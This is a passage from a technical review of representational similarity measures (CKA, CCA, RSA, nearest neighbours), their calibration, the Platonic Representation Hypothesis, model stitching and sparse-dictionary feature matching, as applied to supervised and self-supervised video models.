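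Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) removes that sensitivity. It finds a weighted sum of the columns of $X$ and a weighted sum of the columns of $Y$ that correlate as strongly as possible across clips, then looks for further pairs uncorrelated with the earlier ones. The correlations are the singular values of

$$\Sigma_{XX}^{-1/2}\,\Sigma_{XY}\,\Sigma_{YY}^{-1/2},$$

where each $\Sigma$ is a covariance matrix, and the score is their average. No invertible linear map of either layer can change it, so $X$ and $Y$ score a perfect 1. The drawback is that a direction containing only noise counts as much as the direction that dominates the layer. Two variants try to limit this. SVCCA discards the directions of low variance before it computes the correlations, and PWCCA gives more weight to correlations that account for more of the original activations.

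Representational similarity analysis (RSA) comes from neuroscience, where researchers needed to compare brain recordings with models that have no units in common with them. It computes a distance for every pair of clips within each network, which gives matrices $D_X$ and $D_Y$, and then correlates the two lists of distances by rank:

$$\mathrm{RSA}(X,Y) = \rho_{\text{Spearman}}\big(\mathrm{vec}(D_X), \mathrm{vec}(D_Y)\big).$$

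The score depends only on the order of the distances. Our example scores 0.50 with Euclidean distances. The networks differ in which clips they place closest together, but both place clips that differ in position and colour farthest apart.

Mutual nearest neighbours uses even less of the geometry. For each clip $i$ it takes the $k$ closest clips in each network, $N_X(i)$ and $N_Y(i)$, and averages the overlap:

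$$\mathrm{mKNN}(X,Y) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_X(i)\cap N_Y(i)|}{k}.$$

The score depends only on which clips are neighbours, not on how far apart they are. With $k=1$ the example scores 0, because each clip's nearest neighbour in $X$ is the clip with the same position, while in $Y$ it is the clip with the same colour.

Now add a third network, $Z$, with a single unit for colour and nothing for position: $Z = (-3, 3, -3, 3)^{\top}$.

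| Measure | What leaves the score unchanged | $X$ and $Y$ (same properties, different emphasis) | $Y$ and $Z$ ($Z$ lacks position) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | Rotation, uniform scaling | 0.22 | 0.99 |
| CCA | Any invertible linear map | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| RSA | Anything that keeps the order of distances | 0.50 | 0.87 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours, $k=1$ | Anything that keeps each clip's neighbours | 0.00 | 1.00 |

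The last column is more troubling, because three of the four measures give $Y$ and $Z$ a score of 0.99 or higher even though the position of the hidden ball can't be recovered from $Z$. CKA, RSA and nearest neighbours all depend on the distances between clips. Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* that features that vary little across the inputs contribute little to such distances. CCA fails instead because $Z$ has only one direction, which leaves a single, perfect correlation to average.

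### How a score can be high by accident

A single odd clip can produce a high CKA score. Suppose one network has only a position unit, with values $(-1,-1,1,1)$ on the four clips, and another has only a colour unit, with values $(-1,1,-1,1)$. Their CKA is 0. Add a fifth clip, perhaps a corrupted file, on which both units have the value 10, and CKA rises to 0.91. The nearest-neighbour score is much less affected, because the odd clip is too far from the others to be the nearest neighbour of any of them.

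Too few clips have a similar effect, and here there is a good account of how large it is. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, considered two layers with completely unrelated activations. One might expect the cross-covariance in the numerator of CKA to vanish. They prove that, for standardised and uncorrelated units, its expected squared size is instead

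$$\frac{d_x d_y}{n-1},$$

where $d_x$ and $d_y$ are the widths of the layers. Each entry of the matrix is close to zero, but there are $d_x d_y$ of them. Dividing by the usual CKA denominator gives, for two random layers of equal width $d$, an expected score of about $d/(n+d)$. At the width of a base-sized vision transformer, 768, that is 0.43 with 1,024 clips. With 30 clips, the number that Kowal and colleagues used for concept discovery, it would be 0.96. Getting it below 0.05 would take some 14,600 clips. Real activations concentrate their variance in fewer directions than random ones, so the true baseline is usually lower, but nobody can know how much lower without measuring it.

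Gröger and colleagues show that CKA can also overstate the similarity of layers that are partly similar. If the number of clips stays fixed, the score approaches 1 as the layers get wider, whatever the true value. CCA guarantees perfect correlations when a layer has at least as many independent directions as there are clips, because such a layer can reproduce any pattern across those clips. RSA, by contrast, gives unrelated layers a score near zero at any width. For nearest neighbours, the expected score by chance is $k/(n-1)$ at any width, where $k$ is the number of neighbours and $n$ is the number of clips. This is about 0.01 for $k=10$ and $n=1{,}024$.

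Depth adds a second bias. Researchers rarely know which layer of one model corresponds to which layer of another, so they often compare all pairs and report the highest score. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs and two 24-layer models have 576, so the highest score will tend to be higher for the deeper models even when any similarity is due to chance. Gröger and colleagues confirmed this with pairs of synthetic models made of random numbers, whose highest CKA score was greater with 128 layers than with 2.

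Their remedy is a permutation test. It shuffles the rows of $Y$, so that each clip in one network is paired with a random clip in the other, and recomputes the score a few hundred times. If $\tau$ is the score that only 5% of the results exceed, the calibrated score is

$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s - \tau}{1 - \tau},\, 0\right).$$

Correcting a raw CKA of 0.50 with a threshold of 0.43 gives 0.12. If the reported figure is the highest over all layer pairs, each shuffle has to apply to all layers at once, and the highest value has to be found again for each shuffle. Correcting each pair separately does not remove the depth bias.

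This is the kind of null baseline that the concept-matching study lacked, but it is lenient, because it only rules out that two layers are unrelated. Two networks that respond to real clips would probably pass it even if all they had in common was that both represent dark clips as similar to each other. Gröger and colleagues obtained a calibrated CKA of zero when they passed the same inputs through pairs of unrelated random networks, but those inputs were Gaussian noise, which lacks the brightness differences found in real clips. The scores of untrained networks on the same videos would be a better baseline for claims about what training does. The test also assumes that the clips are independent, so clips cut from the same source video need to be shuffled as a block.

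### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

These corrections matter because of a prominent claim about convergence. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed that as neural networks become larger and more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, whatever their architecture, data or objective. They reasoned that images and texts are different projections of the same world, so any sufficiently good model of either should recover the same underlying structure. If this is right, supervised and self-supervised video models should grow more alike as they improve, and today's models would differ because they are too small.

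The main evidence was that better language models have representations more like those of vision models, even though neither kind had seen the other's data. Gröger and colleagues repeated the analysis with 204 pairs of vision and language models on 1,024 images with matching texts, taking the best pair of layers each time. They then asked how strongly each measure rises with the capability of the language model, before and after calibration:

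| Measure | Correlation with capability, raw | Calibrated |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA with an unbiased estimator | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours, $k=10$ | 0.85 | 0.84 |

Most of the trend in CKA came from better models being wider and deeper. The trend in nearest neighbours remained after accounting for width and depth, both for vision models trained with labels and for self-supervised ones. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose a weaker hypothesis, which they call Aristotelian, that networks converge on which inputs are near each other but not on the distances between them.

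All 204 pairs remained significantly similar by both kinds of measure, so global similarity persisted. Its growth with scale mostly disappeared, although linear CKA still increased somewhat with scale, with a correlation of 0.45.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) disputes whether "local" is the right word, because CKA and nearest-neighbour scores differ in two ways. CKA compares numerical values across all pairs of clips, while nearest-neighbour scores consider only close pairs and compare which clips they contain. To separate these differences, the paper introduces a measure that is global but doesn't compare distance values between models. It links all $n$ samples in each model into a single tree with the smallest possible total length, then counts the fraction of the $n-1$ links that the two trees share. Calibrated scores on this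 measure also rose with model size, and they closely tracked the nearest-neighbour scores across the 204 model pairs (rank correlation 0.968).

They then also required distances to agree. A link or neighbour that both models share counts fully only if its length, after rescaling, is the same in both, and a parameter sets how much a mismatch reduces the credit. At a setting where a 10% difference in length cuts the credit to 0.39, the nearest-neighbour score kept 39% of its original value and the tree score 35%. At the next stricter setting, both kept under 6%. By this measure, the models agree on which items are related, near and far, but differ in the distances between them.

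The second half of that is convincing. I would put less weight on the tree as a measure of global structure, because it always includes the link from each sample to its nearest neighbour, and those links make up at least half of the tree. The strong correlation between the two measures may partly reflect this overlap.

### Tests on video models

*Dynamic Reflections* (Zhu, Han and colleagues, 2025) extended the hypothesis to video. It measured the nearest-neighbour overlap ($k=10$) between 85 vision models or variants and 30 language models on 1,024 captioned YouTube clips. Among the models trained without text, VideoMAEv2, a larger successor of VideoMAE, matched the language models best. It was trained only by masked reconstruction, so this kind of agreement does not require text supervision.

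The scores depend heavily on the test data. Huh and colleagues had left open whether their best score of 0.16, on a scale that ends at 1, meant strong or poor alignment. Zhu and colleagues found that giving the language model ten captions per clip instead of one raised the score by about 60% on average, and that more frames helped too, with some pairs reaching nearly 0.4. They fitted the formula

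$$\text{score} = S_\infty - \big(C_f\, n_f^{-\alpha} + C_c\, n_c^{-\beta}\big),$$

where $n_f$ is the number of frames, $n_c$ the number of captions and the other symbols are constants for each pair of models. Scores from studies that used different clips or captions are therefore not comparable, even when the measure is the same.

The fitted constants allow a rough comparison between TimeSformer, which is trained on action labels, and VideoMAEv2, which is self-supervised. With 16 frames and ten captions, the formula gives a similarity to the language model of about 0.29 for a base-sized TimeSformer and 0.28 for the base-sized VideoMAEv2. The two are about equally close to the language model, but they may not be close to each other. Each could share three of a clip's ten neighbours with the language model even if the two video models had no neighbours in common.

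Zhu and colleagues compared some video models directly, again by nearest neighbours. The set included VideoPrism (which learned partly from text), 4DS (which is self-supervised) and a VideoMAEv2 fine-tuned on Kinetics labels. The models formed clusters that seemed to reflect alignment with language and sensitivity to space and time, and text-supervised and self-supervised models tended to group separately. DINOv2, a self-supervised image model, aligned with more than one cluster. This is some evidence that the training regime affects the geometry of a model's representations. But models within a cluster also tend to share architecture and data, the scores are uncalibrated, and no model in the comparison learned from action labels alone.

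Gröger and colleagues come closest to isolating the effect of labels. They compared VideoMAE models of several sizes with language models, before and after fine-tuning the video models on Kinetics. Calibrated CKA showed no trend with size. Calibrated nearest-neighbour overlap was higher for larger video models, and fine-tuning also raised it. So training on action labels appears to move a masked-reconstruction model's neighbourhoods towards those of language models, plausibly because the labels are short descriptions. The experiment does not show how far the fine-tuned model moved from its starting point.

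You et al. found the same pattern in 143 pairs of vision and language models on video. Every pair was significantly similar in neighbours and in tree links, but the similarity faded as the comparison required distances to agree. The VideoMAE series they tested is weak evidence about the effect of size, because the base and large models are purely self-supervised while the huge one is fine-tuned on labels.

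A video model and a language model can have a perfect neighbour score and still represent the order of events differently. Zhu and colleagues tested this with 180 synthetic clips in which one coloured shape appears before or after another. Each clip has three close variants in the set, with the same colours but a different order or wording. When the score compared three nearest neighbours ($k=3$), many pairs of models agreed almost perfectly. With $k=1$ or $k=2$ they did not, because the models ranked the three variants differently. The language models ranked first the caption that used the same words in a different order, which describes the opposite event.

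Alignment with text also predicts some abilities better than others. Across self-supervised video models, Zhu and colleagues found that it correlated with accuracy in naming actions, estimating depth and tracking boxes, but hardly at all with accuracy in tracking individual points. They suggest that point tracking is too local. Averaging a clip's tokens into one vector blurs the location information that point tracking needs.

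### Comparing video models with brains

Neuroscientists use the same measures to compare networks with human brains. In *One Hundred Neural Networks and Brains Watching Videos* (2025), Sartzetaki, Roig and colleagues used RSA to compare 99 networks with brain scans of ten people who watched 102 short clips. To separate the effect of the training task from that of processing motion, they included three main groups: image models trained to name objects, image models trained to name actions, and video models trained to name actions. The first two groups differ mainly in their task.

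Sartzetaki and colleagues conclude that the classification task matters most for similarity to higher-level brain regions, while the ability to model time matters most for similarity to early visual regions. The classification task can therefore affect a network's geometry, at least as measured against the brain. All 99 networks were trained with labels, including the VideoMAE models, which were used as action classifiers. The study therefore compares different kinds of labels and has no self-supervised group.

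### Joining two networks

None of these scores shows whether one network could make use of the other's activations. Model stitching tests that directly. The researcher takes two trained networks, $A$ and $B$, and freezes their weights. She keeps the layers of $A$ up to layer $\ell$ and the layers of $B$ after layer $m$, and connects them with a small map $S$, often a single linear layer that treats every token alike:

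$$f(x) = B_{>m}\big(S(A_{\le \ell}(x))\big).$$

She then trains only $S$ on the task that $B$ performs. The stitch succeeds if the combined network is nearly as accurate as $B$ alone. For example, $A$ might be a self-supervised VideoMAE and $B$ a TimeSformer trained on action labels. $S$ would then have to convert VideoMAE's tokens into a form that TimeSformer's late layers can use to classify the action.

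In the four-clip example, a stitch from $X$ to $Y$ can reproduce $Y$ exactly by dividing the first column by 3 and multiplying the second by 3, even though the CKA score was 0.22. Like CCA, stitching is unaffected by linear differences, but in stitching the remaining differences matter only if they affect the output of $B$'s late layers.

In *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021) used the method on image networks. They could join networks of the same architecture with little loss of accuracy, even when one had learned from labels and the other by self-supervision. They took this as support for the idea that good networks learn similar representations. They also found that early layers from a network that was wider or trained on more data could improve a weaker network, an effect that a symmetric score such as CKA cannot detect.

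Successfully stitching two networks together does not by itself show that their representations carry the same information. In *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) stitched together networks that relied on very different cues. They also successfully stitched networks trained for other tasks on other kinds of data, and even clusters of random noise, into image classifiers, although noise contains no information about images. These results challenge what had for some years looked like the best evidence that supervised and self-supervised networks are internally interchangeable.

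For example, suppose $B$ sorts clips into 400 actions, and $A$ produces 400 clusters of activations, one for each action, but has nothing else in common with $B$. In a space of 768 dimensions, the centres of 400 clusters will normally be linearly independent, and a linear map can send linearly independent points to any chosen targets. Training can therefore find an $S$ that sends each cluster to an activation that $B$'s late layers already assign to the right action. This would work even if the clusters came from a random number generator that produced one cluster per label. $B$'s late layers would still classify the clips correctly, but they would do so from a code for the answer instead of features of the clip.

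A successful stitch does show that $A$'s layer contains enough information for the task, in a form that a simple map can convert for $B$. But the task may not require much information. $Z$, the network with only a colour unit, would stitch perfectly into a network that names the ball's colour, even though $Z$ doesn't represent the ball's position. On Kinetics, where single frames are enough for most of the accuracy, a stitch between two video models might succeed even if they share nothing about motion. Success on Something-Something-v2, which relies more on motion, would be stronger evidence that they do. A stitch also doesn't show what $A$'s own later layers do with the information, because the stitched network doesn't include them.

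A failed stitch is also ambiguous, because a map that treats each token separately cannot move information between positions. Such a map may fail if $A$ stores the ball's speed in the tokens where the ball was last visible and $B$ reads it from the tokens of the screen.

Fitting $S$ to reproduce $B$'s activations, without using the labels, prevents noise from succeeding. But it brings back the problem of variance. The best linear map from $Z$ to $Y$ reproduces 90% of the variance in $Y$, and the missing 10% is all of $Y$'s information about the ball's position.

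## Can individual features be matched between models?

A score for a whole layer can miss the ball's position if position accounts for little of the layer's variance. Matching features one at a time avoids this, because the correlation between two features doesn't depend on how much of that variance they explain. The hard part is choosing what to match. Researchers have used single neurons, features from a separate dictionary for each model, and features from one dictionary trained on several models. Nearly all of this work concerns still images or language.

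### Why neurons are poor units of comparison

Two networks can encode the same properties without having individual units that match. The four clips described earlier show a red or blue ball behind the left or right half of a screen. One network could have a unit $p$ for position and a unit $c$ for colour, each equal to 1 or −1, while another has the units $(p+c)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(p-c)/\sqrt{2}$. The second set is a rotation of the first, so the CKA score is 1 and a probe can read both properties from either network. But no unit in one network correlates with a unit in the other by more than 0.71 in absolute value. If a unit mixed ten independent properties equally, its correlation with each would be only 0.32.

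The residual stream has no preferred set of axes. If we ignore the rescaling step, we could rotate the stream and adjust the weights that read from it and write to it without changing the model's outputs. In an MLP block, the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which somewhat encourages features to line up with neurons during training. But even there, networks seem to represent more features than they have neurons, which is called superposition, so many neurons respond to several unrelated things.

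*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) compared features with neurons in three image models: a transformer trained on labels, CLIP, and the self-supervised DINOv2. The researchers extracted the features by training sparse autoencoders on every layer. In blind ratings, both the researchers and 16 non-experts found the features easier to interpret than neurons. The researchers also looked for small circuits that account for each model's class scores. In the label-trained model, circuits made of features scored 94% for faithfulness to the full model, against 61% for circuits made of neurons. The gap was wider in DINOv2 (85% against 43%) and CLIP (82% against 32%).

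### Correlating neurons

Some neurons do match between models. In *Rosetta Neurons* (2023), Dravid, Gandelsman and colleagues searched for such neurons in eight image models. The models were a classifier trained on labels, three self-supervised networks, CLIP and three image generators. Rosetta concepts extend this work to video.

The method involves no training, so it has no loss. A generator produces 1,600 images, which the other networks then process. For each neuron, the researchers record a map of where in each image it responds, and they enlarge the smaller maps so that all have the same size. They then correlate every neuron $j$ in the generator with every neuron $k$ in another network, across all images $i$ and positions $x$:

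$$r_{jk} = \mathrm{corr}_{i,x}\big(F^{(1)j}_{i,x},\, F^{(2)k}_{i,x}\big).$$

Two neurons match if each is among the other's five closest. When comparing several networks, the researchers keep only the generator neurons that have a match in every network. This typically yielded about 50 concepts, such as a dog's nose, the colour red or the outline of an object. So for still images, a few individual neurons recur whether or not a network learned from labels.

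Two neurons can be correlated without responding to the same property. In one image of a dog whose tongue is not visible, the matched "tongue" neurons in a generator and a self-supervised network both responded where the tongue would normally be. They may detect the context in which a tongue appears rather than the tongue itself. The matching rule also sets no minimum correlation. It always returns at least one match, because the most highly correlated pair of neurons across any two networks are each other's best match.

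Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) addressed this second weakness in the follow-up, *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*. They kept only pairs in which each neuron was the other's single closest match, and ran the same procedure on untrained networks. The untrained networks produced few matches, and the number did not rise systematically with size. In trained networks, the number of matches grew as a power of the number of neurons, with exponents between about 0.5 and 0.7. Across their image models, which ranged from about 40,000 to 600,000 neurons, these exponents imply that the number of matches grows roughly four to seven times, while the matched share of all neurons falls to between a quarter and just under a half of what it was.

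They explain this with a model of how a network divides limited capacity among features. Let $s_r \ge 0$ measure how cleanly a single neuron isolates the $r$-th most important feature, whose importance falls off as $w_r \propto r^{-\beta}$ with $\beta > 1$. A network of $N$ neurons solves

$$\max_{s_r \ge 0} \sum_r w_r \log(1+s_r) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_r s_r \le \kappa N,$$

where $\kappa$ is a constant. In the solution, only the most important features get a clean neuron, and their number grows as $N^{1/\beta}$. The measured exponents would put $\beta$ between about 1.4 and 2. All other features remain in mixtures that differ from one network to the next.

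If this account is right, neuron matching finds the most important shared features but misses many others, so an unmatched neuron is weak evidence that the other network lacks the feature. The image encoders in the 2026 study learned by image-text contrast, self-distillation or masked reconstruction, not from class labels, so its scaling results don't cover supervised models.

### One dictionary per model

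A sparse autoencoder is meant to separate the mixtures. From an activation vector $x$ it computes feature activations $f$ and a reconstruction $\hat{x}$:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f, \qquad \mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i .$$

The penalty weighted by $\lambda$ keeps most features at zero. Many newer versions drop the penalty and keep only the $k$ largest features (TopK). A researcher can train one dictionary on each model, run both on the same inputs, and pair features that are active in the same places.

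*Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2024; presented at ICLR 2025) matched individual features between two small language models, Pythia and Mamba. Pythia is a transformer, while Mamba has no attention and carries information forward in a state that it updates at each token. Both learned to predict the next token on the same text collection, so they differ in architecture but not in training objective or data.

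They trained a dictionary of 24,576 features on each of Pythia's 12 layers and Mamba's 24, then ran a million tokens through both. For each Pythia feature they took the highest correlation with any Mamba feature, in any layer. To interpret the result, they repeated the search with a second Pythia trained from a different seed, and with a second set of dictionaries trained on the first Pythia:

| Pythia's features compared with | Average best correlation |
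|---|---|
| Mamba's features | 0.74 |
| Features of a Pythia trained from another seed | 0.76 |
| Features of a second set of dictionaries on the same Pythia | 0.81 |

For raw neurons, Pythia and Mamba showed almost no similarity.

The last row compares dictionaries for the same model. Their average is still well below 1, at 0.81, which is the realistic ceiling for this method. One reason is that dictionaries can divide the same content differently. Suppose one has a feature for moving objects, active on 10% of tokens, and the other has separate features for balls and cars, each active on half of those tokens. If activations are simply on or off, the correlation between "moving object" and "ball" is only 0.69, although both dictionaries describe the same objects. Two dictionaries can differ in this way even when their reconstruction error and sparsity are equal.

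Two things inflate the 0.74, which looks high against that ceiling. First, Mamba's 24 dictionaries offer twice as many candidates as Pythia's 12, which tends to raise the best correlation. Second, more than 30% of Pythia's features had a match above 0.95, and the pairs near 1 that Wang and colleagues inspected were typically features for a single token, such as a punctuation mark. Both models receive the same tokens, so an untrained network might well produce some of these matches. More complex features mostly scored between 0.3 and 0.8, and features below 0.2 were mostly uninterpretable.

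They partly correct for this by subtracting each feature's correlation with the other Pythia from its correlation with Mamba. The difference was close to zero for more than 60% of features. This result is more convincing because a trivial feature's high scores in both comparisons cancel out.

### From matched features to a circuit

The researchers then asked whether the two models perform the same computation. Their test case was induction, a language model's tendency to predict B after a text of the form "A B … A". A transformer usually does this with two attention heads. The first gives each token information about the token before it. When A appears again, the second uses that information to find the token that followed A the first time, and copies it.

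To find the equivalent in Mamba, Wang and colleagues used path patching, a form of activation patching that lets the change affect the output only along chosen routes. They ran the model on a text in which another token replaced B, took the running state just before the second A, and inserted it into the original run, one layer at a time. Patching layer 17 lowered the score for B by 8 to 10 points, depending on the distance between the two As. Patching any other layer lowered it by at most 2.2.

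Further patching showed that a short convolution, which combines neighbouring tokens, merges A and B and writes the result into the state at the token after B. Patching the input to the state at that token lowered the score by 9 to 17 points, while patching it at B had almost no effect.

Both models therefore store B together with the token that preceded it and look it up when A returns, but they use different components, and Mamba does it one token late. This is close to what Barez and colleagues mean by weak universality. The study's researchers acknowledge that their judgement of the circuits' similarity is qualitative. They also patched Mamba's states and the inputs to those states, not the matched features, so the study doesn't show that those features carry out induction.

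Mamba's delay shows a limitation of the matching rule, which compares activations at the same token. If two networks store the same feature at different tokens, the correlation can be close to zero. A stitch that treats each token separately can fail for the same reason.

### One dictionary for several models

Training a single dictionary on several models removes the need to match features afterwards. *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues, 2025) trained one on the final layers of three image models: a transformer trained on ImageNet labels, the self-supervised DINOv2, and SigLIP, which was trained on image-text pairs. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but all three share 6,144 features.

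At each step, the training program picks one model $i$ at random and encodes its activations $A^{(i)}$ as a sparse code. It then decodes that code into the activations of every model. With $\Psi^{(i)}$ as the encoder of model $i$ and $D^{(j)}$ as the decoder of model $j$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{j} \big\lVert A^{(j)} - \Psi^{(i)}(A^{(i)})\,D^{(j)} \big\rVert_F .$$

Firing entropy is one of two measures of how widely the models share a feature. It is 1 if the feature is active equally often in all three models and 0 if it is active in only one. More than 1,000 features had an entropy of 1, and a second group clustered near 0.6, close to the value of 0.63 for a feature that is active equally often in two models and never in the third. But entropy depends only on how often a feature is active, so a feature that fires on 500 patches of ball in one model and 500 patches of grass in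 another also has high entropy.

The other measure, co-firing, avoids this by requiring all three models to activate the feature on the same patch. On average, 33% of a feature's activations in the label-trained model met this condition, compared with 34% in SigLIP and 27% in DINOv2. For roughly the hundred features that contribute most to reconstruction, the proportion was 50% to 80%.

Thasarathan and colleagues conclude that the most important features are also the most universal, because a feature's contribution to reconstruction correlates with its number of co-firings (0.63 overall, 0.89 among features that co-fire often). Both quantities rise when a feature is active more often, so some of the correlation comes from activation frequency alone. They also measure importance by how much a feature helps reconstruct activations, not by how much it affects the model's output.

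The loss can itself create apparent sharing. Suppose balls appear only on grass in the training images, and model A represents the ball while model B represents only the grass. Taken alone, a code $z$ that A's encoder assigns to balls has the best decoder direction

$$d^{B} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[z\,h^{B}]}{\mathbb{E}[z^2]}$$

in model B, where $h^B$ is B's activation minus its average. This is non-zero whenever $z$ correlates with anything in B, so the decoder learns to output "grass". B's encoder in turn learns to activate the same feature on grass, because that helps to reconstruct A's representation of the ball. The feature now fires in both models and looks shared. A picture of a ball on a carpet would reveal the difference, but the training images contain none.

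The loss can also hide features that only one model has. Pairing three encoders with three decoders gives nine reconstructions. A fully shared feature can improve all nine, while a feature found only in DINOv2 can improve just one. Since only a fixed number of features can be active at a time, the active ones tend to be shared. Thasarathan and colleagues acknowledge that their training favours concepts that all the models represent well.

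Some private features still appeared, including several that were active only in DINOv2. Among these were features for lines that converge on a vanishing point and for scenes viewed at an angle. The researchers attribute them to DINOv2's self-supervised training, which matches different views of the same image. That is plausible, but the three models also differ in other ways. Because of the pressure towards sharing, the small number of private features found is also weak evidence of how many exist.

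The same study also compared the joint dictionary with separate ones trained on each model. With a cosine similarity above 0.5 counted as a match, 38% of the joint features had a match in the label-trained model's dictionary, 26% in DINOv2's and 23% in SigLIP's. No random vectors with the same mean and variance passed this threshold. Two separate dictionaries trained on the same model would also differ to some extent, so the low percentages don't show that joint training created the unmatched features.

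### Crosscoders and false differences

A crosscoder also uses one set of features for two models, but its encoder receives the activations of both at once. Lindsey and colleagues introduced it in 2024 to study what fine-tuning changes. Each feature $j$ has a single activation $f_j$ and two decoder vectors, $d_j^{\text{base}}$ and $d_j^{\text{tuned}}$. The original loss adds the two reconstruction errors and a penalty proportional to

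$$\sum_j f_j\,\big(\lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert + \lVert d_j^{\text{tuned}}\rVert\big).$$

If a feature's vector for the base model has a length near zero, researchers classify the feature as new in the fine-tuned model. If its vectors for the two models have similar lengths, they classify it as shared.

In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found two ways this rule mislabels shared features as new. In the first, the penalty shrinks the base model's vector to zero because the feature is weak in that model. Suppose a feature has strength 1 in the fine-tuned model and 0.15 in the base model. With $f_j = 1$ and a penalty of $0.4\,d$, where $d$ is the vector's length, the base vector minimises $(0.15-d)^2 + 0.4\,d$ at $d = 0$. The fine-tuned vector shrinks only to 0.8, so the feature looks new although the base model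 has it.

In the second, the crosscoder splits a shared feature into two, one with a vector only for the base model and one with a vector only for the fine-tuned model. The total penalty for the two is exactly the same as for a single shared feature, so the loss doesn't favor the correct description.

Minder and colleagues tested for both problems on the language model Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. For each supposedly new feature, they measured how strongly its direction appeared in the base model's activations relative to the chat model's. An ordinary crosscoder labelled 3,176 features as new, and most of them failed the test. Replacing the penalty with BatchTopK, which keeps only the strongest features in each batch, largely solved the problem, because splitting a feature then uses two of the limited places instead of one.

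This kind of check would suit a VideoMAE before and after fine-tuning on labels. Fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights, so the base model's directions probably keep much of their meaning. The check would not transfer directly to a VideoMAE and a TimeSformer trained separately, because it involves looking for a direction from one model in the activations of the other, and their coordinates have no common meaning.

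### Sparse dictionaries on video

*Interpreting Video Representations with Spatio-Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, by Dokme and Vishwanath, comes closest to such a comparison for video. They trained separate dictionaries on two self-supervised models, VideoMAE and DINOv2, but did not match features between them. Each dictionary had 6,144 features, with 64 active per token, and was trained on 10,000 clips. The main experiments used the Something-Something-v2 dataset and each model's final layer.

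The stability of a standard dictionary's features over time was measured by correlating each feature's activation in one frame with its activation at the same position in the next. The average correlation was 0.435 for DINOv2's raw activations and 0.277 for the dictionary's features, a drop of 36%. The drop occurs because the dictionary allows only a fixed number of features to be active. With a limit of 64, a hand feature that ranks 64th in one frame and 65th in the next disappears, even though the hand has barely changed.

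This instability also makes features harder to match between models. Suppose two models each have a feature for the ball, but each feature fails to activate on the ball in a random half of the frames. If the ball covers 5% of tokens, the correlation between the features falls from 1 to about 0.5.

Dokme and Vishwanath added a loss that encourages similar features at the same position in neighbouring frames. Combined with a dictionary in which a fifth of the features must reconstruct the activations on their own, this loss raised the correlation to as much as 0.462, higher than that of the raw activations. Reconstruction became less accurate, with explained variance falling from 45% to 28%. The method assumes a still camera, so that the same position shows the same thing from one frame to the next.

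Their second finding is that a feature's interpretability score can depend on which model is used to measure similarity. The score, which they adopted from earlier work on images, is the average cosine similarity between the clips that activate a feature most strongly. A feature that responds to one thing should have similar top clips. When the researchers measured similarity in each model's own activation space, VideoMAE's features seemed far more interpretable, scoring about 0.97 compared with 0.36 for DINOv2's. Both scored about 0.68 when the researchers measured similarity with CLIP instead.

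A geometric effect could produce such a gap. Suppose every clip's vector is the sum of a part common to all clips and an individual part unrelated to any other clip's. If the common part is $m$ times as long as the individual part, the cosine similarity between any two clips is $m^2/(m^2+1)$. This is 0.97 for $m = 6$ and 0.36 for $m = 0.75$. A model with $m = 6$ could therefore score 0.97 even if its features picked out clips at random.

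The same error would affect a comparison of supervised and self-supervised models. If fine-tuning on labels changed the common part of VideoMAE's vectors, the interpretability score could rise or fall even if the features still responded to the same things. Cosine thresholds for matching have the same weakness. Thasarathan and colleagues' random vectors guard against it because they have the same mean and variance as each model's dictionary.

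The CLIP scores don't show which model has the more interpretable features. They stay between 0.668 and 0.683 for both models and all six types of dictionary, and Dokme and Vishwanath do not claim that CLIP is a neutral measure. The features may be equally interpretable, or CLIP may give almost any group of these clips a score near 0.68. Scoring groups of randomly chosen clips would distinguish these two explanations.

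They also tested whether the features matter for recognising actions. They trained a probe on DINOv2's dictionary features and then set the ten with the largest weights to zero. For a dictionary trained with the temporal loss, accuracy fell from 20.2% to 10.9%, while removing ten random features made no difference. DINOv2 itself ran unchanged, so this shows only what the probe depends on. The result is also erratic, since accuracy was higher after removing the top 100 features (16.1%) than after removing the top ten. In another control, a dictionary with random, frozen decoder directions gave the probe almost the same accuracy as a learned one (19.6% against 19.7%), so good probe accuracy doesn't show that a dictionary has found the model's own features.

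None of these studies trained a sparse dictionary across a supervised and a self-supervised video encoder, so the evidence on features shared between the two regimes still comes from Rosetta concepts. Prisma, a toolkit by Joseph and colleagues, could be used for such a test. It supports ViViT and V-JEPA and can train crosscoders, although the pretrained dictionaries that Joseph and colleagues describe are for the image models CLIP and DINO. One practical obstacle is that a joint dictionary needs tokens from both encoders to cover the same part of the clip, and encoders can divide clips differently. In Dokme and Vishwanath's study, VideoMAE divided a clip into 8 time steps of 196 patches and DINOv2 into 16 frames of 256.

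## Does physical information appear at the same depth under different objectives?

Researchers can compare models without matching their tokens or features by training a separate probe on each model and comparing the probes' accuracy. Layerwise probing does this at every layer, producing a curve of how accurately a probe can read a property, such as the direction a ball is rolling, at each depth. If the curves for two networks trained with different objectives rise at the same relative depth, the networks may construct the property at a similar stage. However, the curves show only what information can be decoded. The studies described here compare latent prediction, masked reconstruction and video generation, and none includes a video model trained on labels.

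### What a successful probe shows

The simplest probe averages a layer's $N$ token vectors and applies a linear classifier to the result:

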